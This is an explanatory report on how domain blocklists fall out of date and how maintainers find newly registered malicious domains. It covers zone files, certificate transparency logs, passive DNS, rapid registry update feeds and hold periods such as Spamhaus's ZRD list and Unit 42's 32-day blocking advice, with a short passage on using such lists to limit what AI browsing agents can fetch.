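# Keeping domain blocklists current against newly registered and fast-changing domains

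## What a domain blocklist does and why it goes out of date

A domain blocklist is a list of web domains that software refuses to connect to. A browser checks one before opening a page, a mail server before delivering a message with links, and a network operator before giving a user's machine a site's address. Well-known examples include Google Safe Browsing, Spamhaus and URLhaus. Interisle, a consultancy that measures domain name abuse, reports in its *Research Methodology* that at least one blocklist covers nearly every internet user, since Chrome, Safari and Edge use them, as do most e-mail providers and many company and university networks.

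A blocklist becomes less accurate the longer it goes without an update. It misses harmful sites that went up since the last update, and it still lists some sites that have vanished or whose names have passed to new owners who did nothing wrong. Both errors build up quickly because a new name costs little and takes minutes to buy.

### How a domain comes to exist

Every web name ends in a top-level domain (TLD), such as .com or .top. Each TLD has a registry, the organisation that runs it and keeps the master record of its names. For the generic TLDs (gTLDs), which include .com and .top but not country endings such as .de, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) chooses the registries. It also accredits the registrars, the companies that sell names to the public. There were 3,022 accredited registrars by mid-2026, according to *Submission of Interisle research report*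 (Rose and Aaron, 2026). A buyer pays a registrar for a name that nobody holds, usually for a year, and the registrar enters it with the registry. Late in 2025 one Japanese registrar was selling .bond names for 75 US cents.

A buyer registers a name such as example.com, which is called the registrable domain. They can then create any number of hostnames under it, such as files.example.com, without paying or asking anyone.

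To put a website at a registered domain, the holder also needs web hosting, which is space on a server with a numeric internet address. The holder has to record that address on a nameserver, a machine that answers queries about the domain. The registry's zone file lists every active domain in the TLD with its nameserver. When a user types in the name, the user's device queries a resolver, usually run by the internet provider or employer. The resolver finds the right nameserver through the registry, gets the address from it and returns the address to the device so the browser can connect. This lookup service is the Domain Name System (DNS). A site's operator can point a name to a different server by editing one record, and can put the same pages up under a new name for the price of another registration.

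A resolver with a blocklist withholds a listed domain's IP address, so the connection never starts, while a browser with one shows a warning in place of the page. The browser can block a single page because it has the full web address. The resolver receives only the hostname, so it has to block everything on that host.

A blocklist entry for a registrable domain blocks every hostname under it. This works well when an attacker bought the domain, but it does a lot of damage when the domain belongs to a hosting platform, because thousands of unconnected customers may each have a hostname under it. Phishing pages, which trick people into giving up passwords or card numbers, are often on these platforms. Nearly a third of the 29,300 phishing indicators analysed in CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not* involved hosting platforms.

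### From going live to being blocked

A newly live site goes through five stages before a list blocks it. The first is discovery, when a person or program finds that the domain exists. Next is checking, when a person or program examines the site and decides whether it belongs on the list. The third stage is listing, which adds the entry to the master copy, sometimes after a wait for a second reviewer or a scheduled release. The listing delay is the total time these three stages take, from the site going live to its entry on the list. Delivery then carries the entry to the copies that do the blocking, which update only once per refresh interval. The last stage is the lookup, when the software compares a name with its copy. This takes a fraction of a second but can fail, for example when a device has saved a site's address from an earlier visit and does not query the resolver again.

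The delays in discovering, checking and delivering an entry add up. If new entries arrive at random moments and users' copies refresh every R hours, an entry waits R/2 hours for delivery on average and R hours at worst. Suppose a maintainer needs six hours to discover a site and two to check it, lists it at once, and serves users whose copies refresh daily. The site stays reachable for 8 + 12 = 20 hours on average and 32 at worst. Hourly refreshes would save eleven and a half hours on average, while dropping the check would save two. If checks were slow enough and refreshes already frequent enough, dropping the check would save more, so a maintainer has to measure how long each stage takes before spending money to shorten one. If the operator moves the site to a new domain, the maintainer has to discover it again.

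### How fast the names turn over

Registrars sold 84,961,989 gTLD domains in 2025, about 233,000 a day, by Rose and Aaron's count. The total number of gTLD domains rose only from 233 million to just under 252 million, so most of the new names replaced names their holders had let lapse. By 18 May 2026, security companies had put 8.5 million of the domains sold in 2025, or 10%, on blocklists.

Criminals very rarely renew a domain after its first year. In .bond, which attackers used heavily, the renewal rate for 2025 was 0.5%. Blocklist entries for such domains therefore go out of date within about a year. During that year, the blocklist provides most of the protection, because registrars and registries suspend few of the domains on it. Of 76,892 blocklisted names in the small TLD .loan, only 7.2% left the zone file before their first anniversary. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* for October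 2025 to March 2026 describes attackers buying disposable domains in bulk and moving on to others as defenders catch individual ones.

In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) counted 1,520,050 registrable domains that first appeared on VirusTotal between January and May 2026 and were flagged as malicious by at least five scanners. VirusTotal checks web addresses with scanners from many security companies. January accounted for 444,027 of the domains and each later month for between 238,703 and 316,435, or roughly 8,000 to 14,000 a day over the whole period.

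Mashood and Nabeel used a rule of thumb to separate compromised domains, which are legitimate domains that someone else has broken into, from those created by attackers. They counted a domain as compromised if it ranked among the 500,000 most popular sites on the Tranco list or was at least three years old when it first appeared on VirusTotal. They counted the remaining 1,357,921 domains, or 89.3%, as attacker-created. The rule inflates that share somewhat because it misclassifies hacked sites outside the Tranco cutoff if they are less than three years old or their registration date is missing. Interisle used a different rule and a larger set of domains and put the share at 68%. By both counts, most of the domains were attacker-created, and maintainers can block such a domain whole without cutting off an innocent owner's website and mail.

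Age, measured from registration to first appearance on VirusTotal, could be calculated for 1,158,280 of the attacker-created domains. The median was 60 days. Of these domains, 7.4% appeared on VirusTotal within a day of registration, 29.9% within a week and 90% within 403 days. No domain in this group could be older than three years, because the sorting rule excluded older ones.

These ages do not show how long a domain had been in use, because the data cannot separate the time it lay idle from the time it was in use but undetected. A domain caught on the first day of its campaign after 59 idle days is a success for the defenders, but it enters the study with the same age as one that attacked people for the full 60 days, which is a bad failure. Idle time is common enough to matter. Rose and Aaron report that some criminals leave domains unused for months because scoring systems rate new names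 as riskier, and 2.32 million domains from 2024 were not added to blocklists until between June and December 2025.

A domain's age when VirusTotal first saw it is the longest it could have been in use by then. VirusTotal saw three in ten of the domains within a week of registration, so those had been in use for a week at most. The study doesn't establish how long the other seven in ten had been in use. Even the three in ten may have stayed reachable for longer than a week, because scanners could have flagged them after the first sighting, and any particular blocklist could have added them later still.

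Mashood and Nabeel also found that 77.9% of the attacker-created domains belonged to a batch, which they define as five or more such domains with the same registrar and registration date. That threshold is low for a large registrar. GNAME had the most attacker-created domains, 147,425, or about 135 a day even if spread evenly over three full years. At that rate, almost any malicious domain from GNAME would fall into a batch, whether or not one buyer registered them all. The largest batches, such as the 2,168 domains that NameSilo registered on 6 February 2026, are better evidence of coordination.

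They also found that the median attacker-created domain drew 493 recorded lookups, while the busiest 1% drew more than 91,000 each, so listing a few busy domains late can do more harm than missing thousands of quiet ones. Two server addresses in their data, both at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large part of the web, were each used by over 230,000 malicious domains. Blocking those addresses would also block many innocent sites, so maintainers have to keep tracking individual domain names.

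### What the yearly totals count

Each edition of Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026) pools a year of malware, phishing and spam reports and counts every registrable domain once. The edition of 20 October 2026 covers September 2025 to August 2026 and counts 23.7 million domains, 21% more than the year before, according to Domain Brief's *Neue gTLDs stellen 15 Prozent der Domains*, an article in a German trade newsletter.

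| Edition | Domains reported in attacks | Of these, registered in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 2024 | 8.6 million | 2.6 million |
| 2025 | 19.5 million | 7.3 million |
| 2026 | 23.7 million | 11 million |

The latest total is about 65,000 domains a day. It leaves out most abuse on hosting platforms, because Interisle counts a platform's domain only once, no matter how many of its customers' hostnames appear in attacks. Interisle reported over 1.1 million such hostnames in the 2026 edition, up 67%.

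Any count of abusive domains depends on which feeds go into it. For November 2025, Interisle found 299,369 phishing domains, while the NetBeacon Institute, which uses fewer sources, found 28,076. When ICANN ranked TLDs by abuse in early 2025, one TLD dropped from third place to tenth if only the open feeds were counted. Blocklists also overlap little. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) checked the same 1.79 million names from live DNS traffic against three blocklists, which matched 27, 236 and 2,907 names, so at least 2,644 of the names on the list with the most matches were on neither of the others.

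Pooling many lists still leaves large gaps. In May 2025 the FBI published more than 332,000 domains it had traced to FUNNULL, a company that supplies infrastructure to scam sites. Only 56.6% of them ever appeared on the lists that Rose and Aaron monitor, before or after the FBI's release.

The industry also disagrees over whether a blocklist entry proves abuse. Rose and Aaron argued in June 2026 that bad actors bought at least 10% of the gTLD domains created in 2025, and perhaps 20% allowing for later listings and unlisted domains from the same batches. The October study repeats both figures. Christian Dawson, who directs the i2Coalition, a trade association of domain and internet infrastructure companies, had objected in CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn't, About DNS Abuse*. He pointed out that Interisle counts every entry on its source lists, including those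 the list's publisher didn't assign to a particular type of abuse. ICANN's contracts define DNS abuse more narrowly, as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting visitors to a fake site) and spam that delivers one of these. Dawson also denied that a listing is enough evidence for a registry to suspend a domain.

ICANN researchers similarly said in August that analysts should not treat every listed domain as confirmed abuse, according to Andrew Campling's summary in CircleID's *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure*. Interisle also lacks data on owners, so it cannot confirm that each bulk series has a single buyer, as Domain Brief notes. Rose and Aaron had replied to Dawson in *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse* that his framing minimises the scale of the problem. Dawson answered, again on CircleID, that he does not dispute the scale and that different policy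 questions need different measurements. Both sides have a stake in the debate. Spamhaus and SURBL, whose lists Interisle counts, helped sponsor the October study, and the i2Coalition represents the kind of company that would face stricter duties.

Dawson is right about suspension, which disables a domain for everyone, including its email. A block affects only the list's users, and the maintainer can lift it in the next update, so a weaker standard of proof is defensible for blocking. The 23.7 million figure is useful to someone planning a list mainly as a measure of workload, since it is roughly the number of domains the feeds' publishers had to find and process in a year.

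A domain blocklist could also limit which pages a browsing agent, an AI system that searches the web and opens pages by itself, can open. A weapons-relevant source list would block sites whose technical content could materially help someone build a weapon of mass harm. Such a list would be useful because an agent can find, read and combine scattered technical material for a user within minutes. A model that declines to answer a dangerous question from memory might still summarise a page that answers it, and blocking the fetch works regardless of how the model would have handled the page. Publishers of such material may behave very differently from phishers, though. A phisher needs each victim only once and loses little by dropping a domain after a week. Someone who publishes technical documents probably wants readers to return, and to arrive through search engines and old links, so they have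 a reason to keep the same domain for years. Others may put their files on ordinary hosting platforms, or reappear under a new domain after losing the old one. The studies above measured phishing, malware, spam and fraud, so their turnover rates are at best a rough guide to how fast a weapons-relevant list would go out of date.

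## Finding new domains soon after they appear

No public list shows every domain, so maintainers find new ones in records that registries, certificate issuers and network operators keep for other purposes. Some of these records show a new domain within minutes, while others take a day or more. Each misses some kinds of site entirely.

### Daily zone files

Zone files are the usual starting point because they come closest to a full list of a TLD's domains. A maintainer downloads today's file, compares it with yesterday's and treats every added name as new. ICANN's Centralized Zone Data Service gives approved applicants a daily copy of the file for each participating gTLD. Verisign, which runs .com and .net, says in *Top-Level Domain Zone File Data* that the files for both TLDs omit domains that have no nameserver or that the registrar or registry has put on hold. These omissions matter little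 to a blocklist because such domains don't normally resolve.

A domain registered at a random time appears in the next daily file after 12 hours on average and 24 at most, plus any delay in publishing the file, which can last days. Adam Oest and colleagues found in 2020 that the average phishing campaign took 21 hours from its start to its last victim. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as a reason to look for faster sources.

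The ICANN service has no zone files for country-code TLDs such as .de, as ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee notes in a report on nameserver management (SSAC, 2024). A maintainer has to request those files from each registry separately. Zone files also list only registrable domains, so they never include a new hostname on a hosting platform or a new page on an old site.

### Certificate transparency logs

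Browsers expect a website to have a certificate, which they use to encrypt the connection and confirm which domain they have reached. A certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. The authority also submits a preliminary version to a certificate transparency log, a public record of new certificates, and the log returns a signed receipt to embed in the final certificate. Few authorities took part at first (Scheitle et al., 2018, *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications*). In October 2016, Google announced that its Chrome browser would trust new certificates only if they met its logging policy.

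Anyone can read certificate logs for free and almost live. The logs also cover country-code TLDs, and in earlier work Sommese and two co-authors used them to reconstruct more than half of the domains in several such TLDs. Each entry lists the hostnames that a certificate covers, which sometimes exposes a new site under an old domain. However, the logs omit sites that have no certificate, and a hosting platform can hide its customers' hostnames by covering them all with a single wildcard certificate.

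### What DarkDNS measured

Sommese and colleagues measured how much sooner certificate logs reveal new gTLD domains than zone files do, and how many domains never reach a zone file at all. From 1 November 2023 to 31 January 2024, they read the live stream of logged certificates, extracted the registrable domains and discarded any already in the latest zone files. They looked up the registration records of the remaining domains and kept those registered within 24 hours of the certificate. They also queried each domain's address and nameservers every ten minutes for 48 hours to see when it changed or vanished. They classed a domain as transient, meaning registered and deleted between two daily zone files, if it never appeared in any zone file from the period, with three days' allowance for late files.

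Of the 16.3 million new domains that appeared in the zone files over the three months, 6.8 million (42%) appeared in the logs first. The rest had no certificate that early. Among the ten TLDs with the most detections, the share ranged from 34% in .site to 83% in .bond. Attackers have used .bond heavily, so the logs may allow early detection of a larger share of malicious domains than of new domains in general.

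Half of the domains found early through the logs appeared there within 45 minutes of registration, and about 30% within 15 minutes. Roughly one in five of all new domains appeared within 45 minutes. Part of the delay comes from registries, because a certificate authority can't check a domain until the registry has added it to the live zone. Registries update the zone about every 60 seconds for .com and .net and every 15 to 30 minutes for other gTLDs.

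Sommese and colleagues first counted 68,042 transient domains, or 1% of those detected in the logs. They call this a lower bound, but it includes some names that probably did not exist at the time. Registration lookups failed for 34% of these domains, against 3% of new domains generally. Some were already gone. Others had lapsed before a certificate authority issued certificates for them based on an old check of who controlled the domain, which the rules at the time allowed it to reuse for up to 398 days. About 97% of the names with failed lookups had been registered previously. After removing all the names with failed lookups and some misdated domains, Sommese and colleagues had 42,358 confirmed transient domains, or 0.6% of those detected.

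False leads of this kind should become rarer. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set the rules for certificates, voted to cut the reuse period to 200 days from March 2026 and to 10 days by 2029. The vote also shortens certificate lifetimes, so the logs will contain many more renewals for old domains. A maintainer can filter these out by comparing them with the zone files.

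The researchers used records from the registry for .nl, the Netherlands' TLD, to check how much their method missed. Over the three months, 714 .nl domains were deleted within 24 hours of registration, and 334 of those were registered and deleted between two zone files. The certificate method found 99 of the 334, or 29.6%. If it did equally well in the gTLDs, the 42,358 confirmed cases would imply about 143,000 transient domains, or 0.9% of new registrations. One country's registry is a weak basis for extrapolating to .com, but the result suggests that 1% is a reasonable estimate, though not a reliable minimum.

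Over half of the confirmed transient domains disappeared within six hours. Two large registrars told the researchers privately that, with few exceptions, they remove domains this early because of abuse, a suspended account or credit card fraud. Many early deletions therefore mean that the registrar caught a problem, and it may have deleted a domain bought with a stolen card before the buyer put anything on it.

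### Whether blocklists caught the short-lived domains

Sommese and colleagues then checked ten blocklists, including the Spamhaus domain list, PhishTank and OpenPhish, every day until 29 April 2024. They compared the transient domains with a larger group of domains that did appear in a zone file but disappeared before 1 February.

| | Removed early, but in a zone file | Transient |
|---|---|---|
| Domains checked | 555,491 | 42,358 |
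| Flagged by at least one list | 37,188 | 2,123 |
| Of those flagged: listed before registration | 3% | 1% |
| Of those flagged: listed while the domain was active (for transient domains, on the day of registration) | 92% | 5% |
| Of those flagged: listed after deletion | 5% | 94% |

Only 117 of the 42,358 transient domains, about 0.3%, were on any of the ten lists by the end of the day they were registered. The 94% figure may somewhat overstate how late the lists were, because daily checks don't show what time a domain was listed. If a list added a domain at 2 p.m. and the registrar deleted the domain at 6 p.m., a midnight check would find the entry only after the deletion. The 95% of transient domains that no list ever flagged are also hard to interpret, since some of them never had time to harm anyone.

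An older study, Pawel Foremski and Paul Vixie's *The Modality of Mortality in Domain Names*, gives a more favourable picture of blocklists. It followed 23.8 million domains from their first appearance in network traffic, checking each one 20 times over seven days against three blocklist providers and the nameservers. The study counted blocklisting as a form of death. Within the week 9.3% of the domains had died, after a median of four hours and 16 minutes, according to Dark Reading's *'Short, Brutal Lives'*. Blocklists caught 6.7% of all the new domains, most of them within an hour, while registrars and hosting companies usually took three days or more to act.

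The two results are compatible because blocklists can be quick to add the domains they catch and still miss nearly all of those that last only a few hours. Foremski and Vixie measured how quickly blocklists added domains that already had traffic, counting only those that were eventually listed, while Sommese and colleagues selected the domains that registrars removed fastest.

Blocking a domain after its deletion can still help, because resolvers cache its address, commonly for up to 24 hours. *Lost in Transit*, a 2025 presentation by Sommese, describes a public list built for this purpose. His system adds a transient domain about 30 minutes after its deletion and removes it 24 hours later, in case someone buys the name for a legitimate use. Quad9, a public resolver that blocks malicious domains, used the list in April and May 2025. Of about 42,000 deleted domains, 78% still received at least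 one query. Most of these received fewer than ten, but one received 84,237 in a day. Many of the hostnames queried under that domain hold settings for checking e-mail, so much of the traffic may have come from mail servers processing spam rather than people clicking links.

### Passive DNS

Sensors placed near resolvers record which names people look up and what answers they get. Companies combine these records into passive DNS databases and sell access. *MANTIS* (Deniz, Nabeel and colleagues, 2025) uses one such feed, which comes in versions updated every minute, day or month. Passive DNS covers country-code TLDs and the hostnames on hosting platforms, and a site doesn't need a certificate to appear in it. A domain appears only after somebody on a monitored network looks it up, and that person may be the first victim of an attack.

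ICANN's *Emerging DNS Abuse Trends and Mitigation Strategies* (2026) puts the number of newly observed domains in 2025 at 100.8 million, about 25% of them malicious or suspicious. "Newly observed" means seen in traffic for the first time, so some of these domains may be years old.

Sommese and colleagues compared their certificate feed with a commercial passive DNS feed from the security company DomainTools, using gTLD domains registered on 9 May 2024. The commercial feed found about 5% more new domains, but the two feeds had only about 60% in common, and only 33% for transient domains. Together they found 855 transient domains, while the better feed alone found about 600, based on the paper's percentages. A maintainer who can afford both feeds therefore gains a good deal from the second, though the comparison covers a single day.

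Passive DNS also shows which domains share a server, so a known bad domain can lead to others. Deniz and colleagues found that over 80% of the server addresses hosting malicious domains on a given day had also hosted some in the previous week. In their samples, 6.3% of the domains around such addresses were malicious, against 0.2% of domains in general. But about 94% of these neighbours weren't known to be malicious, so sharing an address is a reason to examine a domain but not enough to justify blocking it.

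CircleID's *The Phishing Domain You Missed Shares a Nameserver*, written by a product manager at a security company, recommends a similar search through zone files. The maintainer looks up a confirmed phishing domain's nameservers and finds the other domains that use them. This can connect domains whose names have no words in common. But it works poorly with a large provider's nameservers, and half of the transient domains in the DarkDNS study used Cloudflare's.

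### Registration records

For each gTLD domain, the registry or registrar keeps a record of the registrar's name, the exact time of registration and the holder's details. Anyone can request this record through the Registration Data Access Protocol, but only for one domain at a time and only by name, so it helps to assess a domain that another source has already found. For example, a network that blocks all new domains for a fixed period needs the registration date.

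Registries limit how often one user may look up registration records. CentralNic, for example, allows 7,200 queries an hour. The DarkDNS researchers needed about 76,000 lookups a day and kept within such limits. The record often comes too late for the shortest-lived domains, and the holder's identity is usually hidden for privacy. ICANN runs a service for requesting the hidden details. Its Board extended the service on 30 October 2025 for up to two years while the community debates a permanent system, according to a briefing by the GAC, ICANN's committee of governments. Individual requests are too slow for finding new sites, but they may help an investigation into who owns a group of them.

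### Verisign's rapid zone updates

Registries process every registration and deletion, so they could publish the changes as they happen, and Verisign once did. Until 2004 it rebuilt the .com and .net zones only twice a day. Larson (2004), in *VeriSign's rapid DNS updates in .com/.net*, announced that from September a new domain would be visible on all the TLDs' nameservers in under five minutes on average. The zone files that outsiders could download still came out twice a day. By 2007, according to comments that ICANN gathered at the time, phishers were exploiting this gap by changing a domain's nameservers just after one file came out and changing them back before the next.

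In March 2007 Verisign asked ICANN for permission to provide the changes every five minutes to registrars and anyone else who wanted them. Commenters expected this to expose fraud and, after looking for flaws, could see no way to misuse it. ICANN answered within three weeks that the service did not appear to raise significant security, stability or competition issues (Jones, 2007, *Proposal #2007003, DNS Update Service*). Verisign's *Internationalized Domain Names ("IDN") DNS Updates* (2009), an application for a smaller companion service, describes two kinds of licence, both with a monthly fee. One let registrars use the data for basic domain services, and the other let registrars and other companies build products such as anti-phishing tools.

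Verisign later ended the service because spammers abused it. According to Sommese and colleagues, attackers took advantage of the short time between a domain appearing in the feed and its owner setting up any protection. The group still argues for reviving rapid updates, with access limited to vetted network operators, law enforcement and researchers. They say each registrar now has to learn the same warning signs for itself as attackers move from one registrar to the next, whereas outsiders with a live view of the whole zone could spot the pattern and warn everyone.

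In 2025 Sommese and the internet researcher KC Claffy proposed that SSAC set up a group to study the idea. The resulting group wants registries and registrars to log every change to a domain's settings in near real time, partly so that owners can notice when an attacker has redirected their domain. The transcript of ICANN's *SSAC Work Session (3 of 3)* records a debate on the plan in June 2026. Rick Wilhelm, a committee member, objected that the internet had become more hostile since Verisign closed its service. He also read out a colleague's warning that a live feed would tell phishers exactly when to impersonate registrars and hosting companies, because people setting up a new domain expect messages from them.

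Gautam Akiwate, a co-author of DarkDNS who presented the plan, replied that attackers can already get most of this data from certificate logs, since about 70% of domains have certificates. But in DarkDNS, the logs revealed only 42% of new domains before the zone files did, so a public live feed would expose the other 58% hours earlier, to spammers as well as defenders. Restricting access, as another member suggested, would reduce the danger. Akiwate noted that zone files are also restricted but are "effectively public", because people collect them and pass them on. However, live data is most useful to spammers in its first few hours, and a copy that leaks a day late reveals little more than the zone file does. Vetted access therefore looks like the better option, provided the registry can trace and cut off anyone who passes the data on live.

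The group is also weighing who should publish the logs. SSAC's *DNS Transparency WP* (2026), the slides for the session, compares a central service with separate feeds from each registry. A central service would give users one place to connect, but it would be expensive to run and a single point of failure. Separate feeds would let each registry keep control over access, but users would have to find and combine them. Warren Kumari, another member, thought the central version far more useful but said ICANN would have to make it compulsory, which was "basically never going to happen". The registry for Sweden's .se has shown interest in publishing its own log. SSAC can only give advice, and in June the group was still discussing which options to describe, so a maintainer planning a list now can't count on a live feed for .com.

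### User reports and spam traps

User reports give a page's full address, so they can reveal a hacked page on a respectable site or one customer's page on a hosting platform. Spam traps, which are e-mail addresses that no person uses, work similarly. Any mail they receive is unsolicited, so the links in it are worth checking. An organisation can run its own traps, but reports usually come through a shared service or a public form.

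VirusTotal, which shares what its users submit for scanning, is one of the largest such sources. In its hourly feed, Deniz and colleagues counted two to five million web addresses a day in September 2023, many of them harmless. They selected about 3,000 new domains a day that were very likely used in attacks and started their search through shared servers from these.

Such sources are always late, because they receive nothing until a message has gone out or a user has grown suspicious. They also depend on how a site gets its visitors. A phishing site has to contact strangers, some of whom will report it, and some of the addresses it contacts will be spam traps. A site with weapons-relevant technical material sends no spam, and people who went looking for it have little reason to report it.

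### Finding a site by its subject

Zone files, certificate logs, passive DNS and registration records contain names, servers, dates and lookups, but not what a site is about. This is enough to find many phishing sites, because phishers often imitate a bank's name and reuse servers from attacks the week before. But a site that publishes dangerous technical documents can have any name and use an ordinary hosting company, so a maintainer has to look at pages to find one.

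A crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) could visit every new domain but would miss much of what matters. Registrars sold about 233,000 gTLD domains a day in 2025, by Rose and Aaron's count, so visiting them all would mean loading fewer than three front pages a second. Many of those pages would be empty or show a registrar's placeholder on the first day, and documents often sit several links below the front page. The crawler would also miss files added to older sites, since adding a file doesn't require registering a domain. Scanning the rest of the web is much harder, as Deniz and colleagues note, because it means analysing billions of pages, and cloaking can defeat the scan by showing checkers harmless content.

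Search engines have already done much of this crawling, so a maintainer can run a fixed set of topic queries on a schedule, in several languages, and check any new results. This finds a page only after a search engine has indexed it, but the delay matters less for a list meant to protect browsing agents, because agents also find many of their pages through search. A small crawler can revisit sites already on the list to look for new links, since people who publish on a narrow subject tend to link to one another. A company that runs browsing agents can also use its own logs of the pages they open. Like passive DNS, these logs show a page only after the first visit, but they include the full address, and the company can check the text that the agent received.

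Registration data becomes useful again once a site is on the list. If the site disappears, a maintainer can watch certificate logs for similar names, check passive DNS for new domains on the same server, and search for distinctive sentences from the old pages. The text search is the most likely to work if the publisher has changed both the name and the host.

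## Blocking every new domain for a fixed period

Finding a new domain doesn't show whether it is harmful, and a phishing site can do most of its damage while somebody checks. A hold period deals with this delay by blocking every new domain by default for a fixed time, from a few minutes to about a month. The domain then becomes reachable unless a check has found a reason to keep blocking it. The drawback is that the hold also blocks harmless new sites.

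The blocking period can start when a domain is registered or when someone on a monitored network first looks it up. Starting at registration requires the registration date, which some country-code registries don't publish, and the period keeps running while the domain sits unused. Starting at the first lookup works for any TLD, but the service usually learns of the domain from that lookup and so lets the first visitor through.

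Networks also differ in how they handle a new domain. The strictest response is to refuse the connection. A browser can instead show a warning that the user may click past, or the network can isolate the page by opening it on a remote machine, so that any malicious code runs there. Mail servers can also use greylisting, which means temporarily rejecting a message. A properly run sending server tries again later.

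### Spamhaus's Zero Reputation Domain list

Spamhaus launched its Zero Reputation Domain list (ZRD) in December 2016. According to *Newly registered domains* (Branagh, 2016), the reasoning is that criminals often use a domain as soon as they have bought it, while legitimate organisations rarely do.

Spamhaus automatically adds new domains to its Zero Reputation Domains (ZRD) list, without waiting for evidence of abuse. It also adds dormant domains that become active, so an attacker can't always avoid the list by buying a name and leaving it unused at first. A domain stays on ZRD for 24 hours. It then drops off, or moves to another Spamhaus list if other tests have found it malicious, according to Spamhaus' *Zero Reputation Domains (ZRD) boost against fraud & phishing on your network* (2018).

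A mail server queries ZRD while a message is arriving, and the reply shows how long ago Spamhaus first saw the domain. According to Spamhaus' *Available Zones*, a reply ending in 2 means less than two hours, 3 means two to three hours, and so on up to 24, which means 23 to 24 hours. Each user can therefore choose a block shorter than the full day. For example, a server that acts only on codes up to 6 blocks new domains for six hours.

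Spamhaus' *SMTP session phases* recommends different responses depending on where the new domain appears. The receiving server should reject the message if the domain is in the sending server's own name, greylist it if the domain is only in the sender's address, and raise its spam score if the domain is in a link in the text. New businesses can still have their mail rejected. Spam Resource (2023), a blog about e-mail delivery, describes a sender whose mail bounced because of a ZRD listing, and advises legitimate senders to let a new domain age before using it, which attackers can also do.

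There is little published evidence that ZRD works. Branagh quotes one pilot customer, a British e-mail security company, which found that the list cut the spam needing resource-intensive content scans by about a third. The customer said the usual daily reduction was 20 to 30%, all of it mail that other lists had missed. That is a large gain, but Spamhaus chose the customer, and the post gives no count of legitimate messages blocked by the list.

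### What other filtering services do

Cisco's Umbrella, a DNS filtering service for organisations, labels a domain "newly seen" for 24 hours after any Umbrella user first looks it up, including home users of Cisco's free OpenDNS service. By default, the label appears in the customer's reports but doesn't block the domain. Cisco Umbrella's *DNS Security Categories* lists malware, phishing and command-and-control (servers that send orders to infected machines) as the three categories that are on by default. Cisco strongly recommends that customers begin with reports alone, because many newly seen domains are harmless.

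Umbrella lets the first lookup through and adds the domain to the list about five minutes later. The delay can be longer because the service doesn't necessarily process all of its logs. Such delays may explain a complaint by rkbeetle on Cisco's forum, *Domain Classified as "Newly Seen Domains" Days After Initially Seen*. A client had registered a domain in November and used it without trouble for two days in January before Umbrella blocked it as newly seen. Curtis Wiseman, a Cisco employee, has since announced a second version that uses the company's full passive DNS data instead of a statistical sample.

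Cloudflare's Gateway has one category for domains registered in the past 30 days and another for domains first looked up in that period. Cloudflare's *Domain categories* recommends allowing or isolating both, so that customers don't block trusted sites by accident. Netskope, another filtering company, also labels domains as new for 30 days and prefers isolation to blocking, though isolation requires an extra licence.

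Other companies leave more of the choice to the customer. DNSFilter's *The Risks and Dangers of New Domains* describes a 24-hour category and a 30-day category, and advises users to visit a domain in either only if they are very confident it is safe. Infoblox describes a 72-hour window with two feeds, one based on first activity and the other on registration. DomainTools sells seven versions of its feed of newly observed domains, with windows from five minutes to 24 hours.

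### Palo Alto Networks' advice to block for 32 days

The strictest advice comes from *Newly Registered Domains*, published in August 2019 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It recommended blocking every domain for 32 days after its registration or a change of ownership. Palo Alto Networks sells the filtering it recommends for this. At the time, cautious companies were blocking or watching new domains for a few hours to a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Should Companies Block Newly Registered Domains?*.

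Unit 42 supported its advice by reporting that over 70% of new domains were "malicious", "suspicious" or "not safe for work". Only 1.27% were malicious, meaning they hosted malware, phishing or command-and-control servers. The suspicious group included parked domains, which show a placeholder, and sites with too little content to classify. Many legitimate sites look like that in their first weeks because the owner hasn't built them yet. The third group included nudity and gambling, which an employer may want to block regardless of a domain's age. Infosecurity Magazine wrongly reported that over 70% of the top-level domains studied were bad.

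The 1.27% is about 18 times the 0.07% that Unit 42 found among the 10,000 most popular sites, so newness is a warning sign. The 1.27% is probably an underestimate, since Unit 42 notes that some malicious domains disappear before any security company detects them. Later estimates are much higher. Rose and Aaron found at least 10%, and ICANN found about 25%, though ICANN's figure covers newly observed domains and includes suspicious ones. Akamai, a large network company, flagged 20.1% of new domains, or 13 million, as malicious, according to Sommese and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from what each count includes. For example, Rose and Aaron included domains listed for spam and allowed months for domains to be listed.

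Unit 42 describes the first 32 days as the best window for detecting malicious new domains, but doesn't publish how old the domains were when detected, so readers can't compare 32 days with 14 or 60. Two of its cases show why a one-day block may be too short. A phishing site imitating Netflix used a domain registered on 4 July 2019, drew its first recorded traffic on 6 July, after a 24-hour block would have ended, and stayed active until 17 July. Attackers used another domain to control malware on the day they registered it and kept it for four weeks.

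### How many harmless domains a hold blocks

Unit 42 counted about 200,000 new domains a day, so a 32-day hold would block about 6.4 million domains at any time. If 1.27% are malicious, each day's new domains include 2,540 malicious ones and 197,460 others. The table shows how these numbers change with the later estimates, still assuming 200,000 new domains a day.

| Estimate of the malicious share | Malicious domains a day | Other domains a day | Others blocked per malicious domain |
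|---|---|---|---|
| 1.27% (Unit 42) | 2,540 | 197,460 | 78 |
| 10% (Rose and Aaron) | 20,000 | 180,000 | 9 |
| 20.1% (Akamai) | 40,200 | 159,800 | 4 |

The number of new domains has grown since 2019. Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Update* for April to September 2025 counted 43.5 million in six months, or about 238,000 a day. At that rate, a 32-day hold would block about 7.6 million domains at any given time.

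These ratios give a rough break-even point. If 1.27% of the new domains that people try to open are malicious, a hold is worthwhile only when a visit to a malicious site does at least 78 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a harmless one. If 10% are malicious, the harm need only be nine times as great. Either condition may be easy to meet for a company that could lose its payroll to a stolen password.

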